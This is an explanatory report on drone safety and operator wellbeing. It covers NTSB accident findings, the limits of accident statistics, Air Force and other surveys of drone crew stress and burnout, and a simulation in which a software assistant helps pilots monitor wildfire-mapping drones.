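Some investigations divide responsibility between the pilot and the manufacturer. RecallCheck's *Apellix B1 Washing Drone* reproduces NTSB findings on a cleaning drone that became erratic near air-conditioning equipment in February 2024 and seriously injured its pilot. The NTSB cited both the pilot's failure to enter the command that shuts down the motors and the manufacturer's failure to explain that command properly in its manuals. The inadequate explanation makes the pilot's failure look less like carelessness. Organisations can still face lawsuits when an official finding names the pilot, as in Orlando, where the boy's mother sued the city and Sky Elements.

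Blame also depends on which side of an accident investigators examine. Commercial UAV News' *The challenges of investigating mid air collisions between drones and traditional piloted* criticises an NTSB report on a collision between a helicopter and a drone. The report described the helicopter and its pilot in detail and blamed the pilot of the "other aircraft", but included nothing about the drone or its pilot. This omission made the drone look like a rogue to readers, whether or not its pilot had been flying legally.

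### Mechanisms without rates

A single well-documented accident can prove that something is possible. The Melbourne accident showed that a pilot can miss a number on the screen, but the report cannot show how often pilots miss such numbers and nothing goes wrong.

Accident reports alone, however many are read, cannot show whether a factor makes accidents more likely. Suppose that 1,000 drone shows led to ten accidents, and that crews were rushed in nine of the ten. If crews were rushed at 900 of the shows, the accident rate was 1 per cent for both rushed and unrushed crews, and rushing made no difference. If they were rushed at only 100, the rate was 9 per cent for rushed crews and about 0.1 per cent for the others. The accident reports would be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires records of the shows that had no accident.

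The Orlando pilot's one serious accident in about 300 shows is misleading as an accident rate for a related reason. Investigators asked how many shows he had flown only because one had gone wrong, and pilots with 300 safe shows do not appear in accident reports. The Melbourne pilot's 32 accident-free flights before that night were not strong evidence of safety either. By the same 3/n rule that applied to NASA's traffic conflicts, the true accident rate could still have been as high as about 9 per cent.

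Accident counts are also hard to compare between models and years, because use and reporting vary. The drones in Orlando and Durham were the same model, but that model may be unreliable or just widely used. The AAIB investigated three folding-arm failures in 2021 and one in 2026. The fault may have become rarer, police forces may have flown the model less, or some operators may not have reported a hard landing in an empty field. Publicity also affects which accidents people hear about. In 2026, drones fell onto a marina during the Vivid Sydney festival, landing within metres of people, according to a witness in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*. A similar failure at a rehearsal with no audience might never have reached the news.

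The reports that operators would file under the proposed Part 108 would help to estimate how often these mechanisms cause accidents, but they would not record how many crews launched close to the wind limit without an accident. Show companies could count those launches themselves with software like that used in Melbourne, which displays the wind speed on every flight. They would need to save the highest reading from each flight and compare it with the limit.

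## Surveys and interviews with operators

Investigators know the Melbourne pilot felt "terrified" because the crew had recorded their own conversation. There are no such recordings of ordinary shifts, so researchers have to ask operators what the work is like. The largest surveys come from the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, which questioned drone crews repeatedly between 2009 and 2017. A crew includes a pilot, a sensor operator who works the cameras, and an intelligence coordinator.

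### Stress in Air Force crews

A 2011 study covered 864 operators of Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk drones, who rated their stress from 0 to 10 and filled in health questionnaires. Most of the crews flew the Predator or the Reaper, which can carry missiles. Others flew the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft. The table combines results reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine and Scientific American's *Drone Wars*.

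| | Predator and Reaper | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots reporting high stress | 46% | 44% |
| Sensor operators reporting high stress | 41% | 48% |
| Operators with signs of clinical distress | 17% | 25% |

Unarmed Global Hawk crews in the 2011 comparison did not have much less distress than armed crews, which suggests that firing weapons was not the main cause. *Eye in the sky*, a research review by Wallace and Costello (2017), adds that the unarmed crews had higher rates of emotional exhaustion and cynicism. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, reaches the opposite conclusion about burnout but calls its evidence preliminary. The 2011 comparison can't isolate the effect of weapons because the crews also flew different aircraft on different missions, but it doesn't support the idea that unarmed surveillance is an easy job.

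The crews blamed long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the "mind numbing" task of watching sensor feeds for their stress. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues surveyed 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew in 2012 and found similar causes (*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, 2014). Some crew worked six-day weeks, or four 12-hour shifts in a row. None listed combat as a top source of stress.

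The 2012 survey measured distress with 45 questions about the previous week, on topics such as sleep, concentration and relationships. Scores could range from 0 to 180, and 11 per cent of crew scored 63 or more, the threshold for high distress. Chappelle and colleagues say high distress was about twice as likely among people who worked more than 50 hours a week, worked evenings or nights, or had done the job for over two years. Their confidence intervals suggest the odds were nearer 1.6 times as high for long hours and long service, and 1.9 times as high for evening or night work.

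Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas surveyed 426 U.S. Air Force Predator and Reaper operators for *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (2011). Full-time active-duty crew were more than twice as likely as National Guard and Reserve crew to report exhaustion and cynicism. This also points to working conditions as a factor, since both groups operated the same aircraft types.

Exhausted drone crews may still think they do their job well. *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper "drone" operators* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) found high exhaustion in about 20 per cent of the 1,094 crew members surveyed, but only 3 per cent had a low opinion of their own effectiveness. The survey did not test whether crew members judged their effectiveness correctly.

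Drone crews can find watching distressing even when nobody fires. They get to know soldiers on the ground through radio and text messages, and then see them in danger. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stress of combat reaches drone crews* (2012), an Air Force psychiatrist said that crew members can feel guilty simply because they cannot help. The crew of an unarmed scout drone may feel this more, since they have no means of intervening. In one-to-one interviews reported by PBS's *As drone use surges pilots report high stress levels*, operators also took great pride in protecting those troops.

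Air & Space Magazine's *Drone Pilots Find it Hard to Balance Warfighting With Personal Lives* describes a 2014 US Government Accountability Office report, which found that the Air Force had tripled its drone pilots since 2008 but their workload had still increased. Commanders kept asking for more flights. Autonomy could also fail to reduce workload, because if one person can supervise four aircraft instead of one, an employer can fly more aircraft instead of shortening shifts.

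### Did conditions improve?

A similar survey in 2010 had found high distress in about 20 per cent of 670 crew, so the rate roughly halved in two years. Between the surveys, the Air Force assigned psychologists to drone units, and some commanders made shifts more predictable. Chappelle and colleagues think these changes may have helped but warn against comparing the two surveys directly.

One reason is that the method changed. In 2010, researchers visited squadrons and handed out paper forms, sometimes at briefings before or after missions. In 2012, commanders emailed a link and crews answered online. Crews may report more distress than usual just after a mission and less when the survey comes from a commander, even if it is anonymous.

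The share of crew members with more than two years in the job fell from 64 to 42 per cent, but this would explain little of the improvement. With the 2010 mix of newcomers and veterans, the 2012 distress rate would still have been only about 12 per cent. The share on evening or night shifts rose from 43 to 82 per cent, which should have raised distress. Some real improvement is therefore likely, though its size and cause are uncertain.

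One Predator squadron redesigned its shifts in 2006, but it had too few people to adopt the best practices fully, and some crew preferred other arrangements. A survey that December found fatigue "essentially unchanged", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Who answers, and how researchers count

About half of the crews did not answer the 2012 survey. If non-respondents were distressed twice as often as respondents, the rate of distress across all crews was about 16 per cent; if they were distressed half as often, it was about 8 per cent. Either is possible, because exhausted operators may have had no time for the survey and contented ones may have seen no reason to fill it in.

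Surveys of current operators miss people who have left the job. A former sensor operator told Scientific American that burnout had driven some officers out and that his unit had replaced almost everyone between 2006 and his retirement in 2011. Suppose 20 of a unit's 100 operators are exhausted, and ten of them leave and are replaced by fresh recruits. The surveyed exhaustion rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the job is as tiring as before.

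Survey results can depend as much on the question and the threshold as on who answers. In the 2011 study, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress, but only 17 per cent of the crews showed clinical distress. The 2012 survey found that 1.6 per cent of crew had severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, while another Air Force study, published in 2014, reported 4.3 per cent because it also counted moderate symptoms. In Wood, Chappelle and colleagues' *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, clinicians interviewed 85 crew and found no current cases of the disorder caused by remote warfare.

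Wallace and Costello describe a study of Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2011, in which drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft had similar rates of mental health problems after statistical adjustment. Both had lower rates than other Air Force personnel. But pilots can lose permission to fly if they report a problem, and military personnel are two to four times as likely to report symptoms in anonymous surveys as in screenings that identify them. Medical records are therefore better for counting treatment than for estimating how many people have problems.

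### Surveys since 2016

The Air Force surveyed 1,161 Predator and Reaper crew in 2016 and 2017 about sleep, exercise, alcohol, caffeine and medical care. Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues reported the results in *Reassessment of Occupational Health Among U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* (2017). The estimated response rate was 40 per cent, down from 49 per cent in 2012.

A much smaller Israeli survey had less alarming results. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, questioned 41 drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were below the levels used for diagnosis, though a low average doesn't rule out serious problems for some of them.

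*Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 62 Chinese military drone operators at high altitude. Of these, 45 per cent had memory problems, 44 per cent had neck pain and 40 per cent had insomnia. Poor work schedules were again prominent, ranking as the leading risk with a score of 0.725, just ahead of thin air at 0.717. Half of the score's weight went to how much worse symptoms were among exposed operators, and only a fifth to how many operators were exposed. Since 60 per cent of operators reported thin air as a hazard and 29 per cent reported irregular schedules, giving slightly more weight to the number exposed would have put thin air first.

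The response rate was 100 per cent, but the researchers had excluded anyone who was unavailable or gave incomplete answers. All 62 participants came from one unit, and they reported both their own symptoms and their working conditions. Someone who sleeps badly may be more likely to call the schedule unreasonable, which would make the link between schedules and symptoms look stronger than it is. The result agrees with the American surveys on the importance of schedules, but it is weak evidence of how common these symptoms are among drone operators elsewhere.

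The US defence act for fiscal 2026 orders a new study of drone crews, including their rates of burnout, depression and anxiety, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The study is much needed because the main American results are more than a decade old and describe crews operating one aircraft at a time.

### What firefighters and medical pilots need

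At workshops with NASA and the US Forest Service, people who work in wildland firefighting said they lacked continuous surveillance of fires, aircraft that could keep flying in poor visibility, technology for operating several types of aircraft together, and timely data for urgent decisions. Drones could fill some of these gaps, but US firefighting standards still class small drones as an airspace hazard. Firefighters therefore have reason to want both more automated surveillance and strict control over where drones fly.

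*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, summarises these workshops and describes a simulation. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In half of the runs, a software assistant scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100, sent chat messages when the score changed, and recommended a response. In the others, the pilots had to notice problems themselves. In each run, either one drone's battery drained too fast or bad weather affected all four drones.

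| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average workload rating | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Average awareness rating (out of 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Without the assistant, most pilots missed the failing battery but felt about as aware as they did with it. Seven of the ten said the display without the assistant had given them the information they needed, and it did show the battery reading.

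Dulchinos and colleagues understate their result when they report no significant difference in objective performance. Eight pilots dealt with the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none did so only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur less than once in 100 experiments. Comparing response times was less useful because only two pilots responded to the battery problem without the assistant.

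Six of the ten pilots valued having the assistant share the monitoring, and one said it "made sure I didn't miss anything". Several wanted it to give reasons for its recommendations without being asked. The pilots had final authority to change or reject any plan, but nine of them followed the recommendation in both runs. The assistant's warnings were scripted and correct, so the simulation can't show whether the pilots would have caught a bad recommendation.

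Pilots in NASA's 2019 study and the FleetScape trials asked for changes that would likewise have software do routine work and let the pilot decide what to do.

Research on medical deliveries has focused more on how pilots perform than on what they want. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) studied certified pilots on real flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test sites in New York State, using surveys and observers who rated their airmanship. With more autonomy, the drones strayed less from their planned routes, but the pilots' performance and awareness hardly changed. The pilots were few and similar to one another, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Rural flights often had poor connections, and conflicts with other aircraft could be hard to detect. Medical pilots in these areas may benefit more from reliable warnings than from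 software that keeps the drone closer to its route.

### Stated trust

Trust ratings are hard to interpret if people are rating different things. In the wildfire simulation, the researchers could not tell whether pilots were rating the assistant or the whole control station. The average rating was high both with and without the assistant, and only 0.2 points higher with it, although pilots relied on the assistant heavily when it was present.

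Surveys of officers, cadets or soldiers may also fail to predict how far they would rely on a machine they have never used. An officer asked "Would you trust a robot to evacuate a casualty?" has to imagine the robot, the terrain and the alternative. The officer may answer no after picturing the robot stuck under fire, yet send it when the alternative is to risk four stretcher-bearers. Such an officer would report low trust in the robot but still rely on it, as busy people did with automation in the 2004 experiment.

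A more useful question would describe the choice, for example how often the robot breaks down and how much danger the stretcher-bearers face. Varying one detail at a time would show what changes people's answers. Researchers would still need to compare those answers with decisions in an exercise, where sending the robot has consequences.

### Feeling overloaded

Operators can also underestimate how well they are doing. The FleetScape pilots felt less aware with the largest fleet, although their test scores held steady. Sensor readings rarely showed overload in the Fort Campbell commander who felt "red lined".

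Such complaints are still worth investigating, because an operator who performs well by working at full capacity may be unable to handle the extra work of an emergency. A test on a normal run does not measure spare capacity.

### Pressure to keep flying

Operators are often the only source of information about work that does not appear in the flight plan. In the 2012 Air Force survey, crew complained that supervisors gave extra tasks to whoever was in sight instead of sharing them fairly. They also described cancelled leave and unpredictable shift patterns. A record of aircraft per pilot would include none of this, and two pilots with the same number of aircraft could have very different workloads.

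Rules on rest may also give a misleading picture of how tired crews are. The former sensor operator interviewed by Scientific American said that crews had to get eight hours of uninterrupted sleep before a shift, but that he felt constant pressure to keep up the pace. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, checked 72 Reaper crew before, during and after missions in 2016 and 2017. They describe units using waivers of the rest rules to sustain extended shifts.

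Police forces and delivery companies could ask their own operators about such pressure and the shortcuts they use to cope with it. In a control room with six pilots, though, a manager could probably identify a respondent from their shift and length of service. An outside body could collect answers from many companies and publish only the combined results, including how often pilots had wanted to stop a flight but felt unable to.
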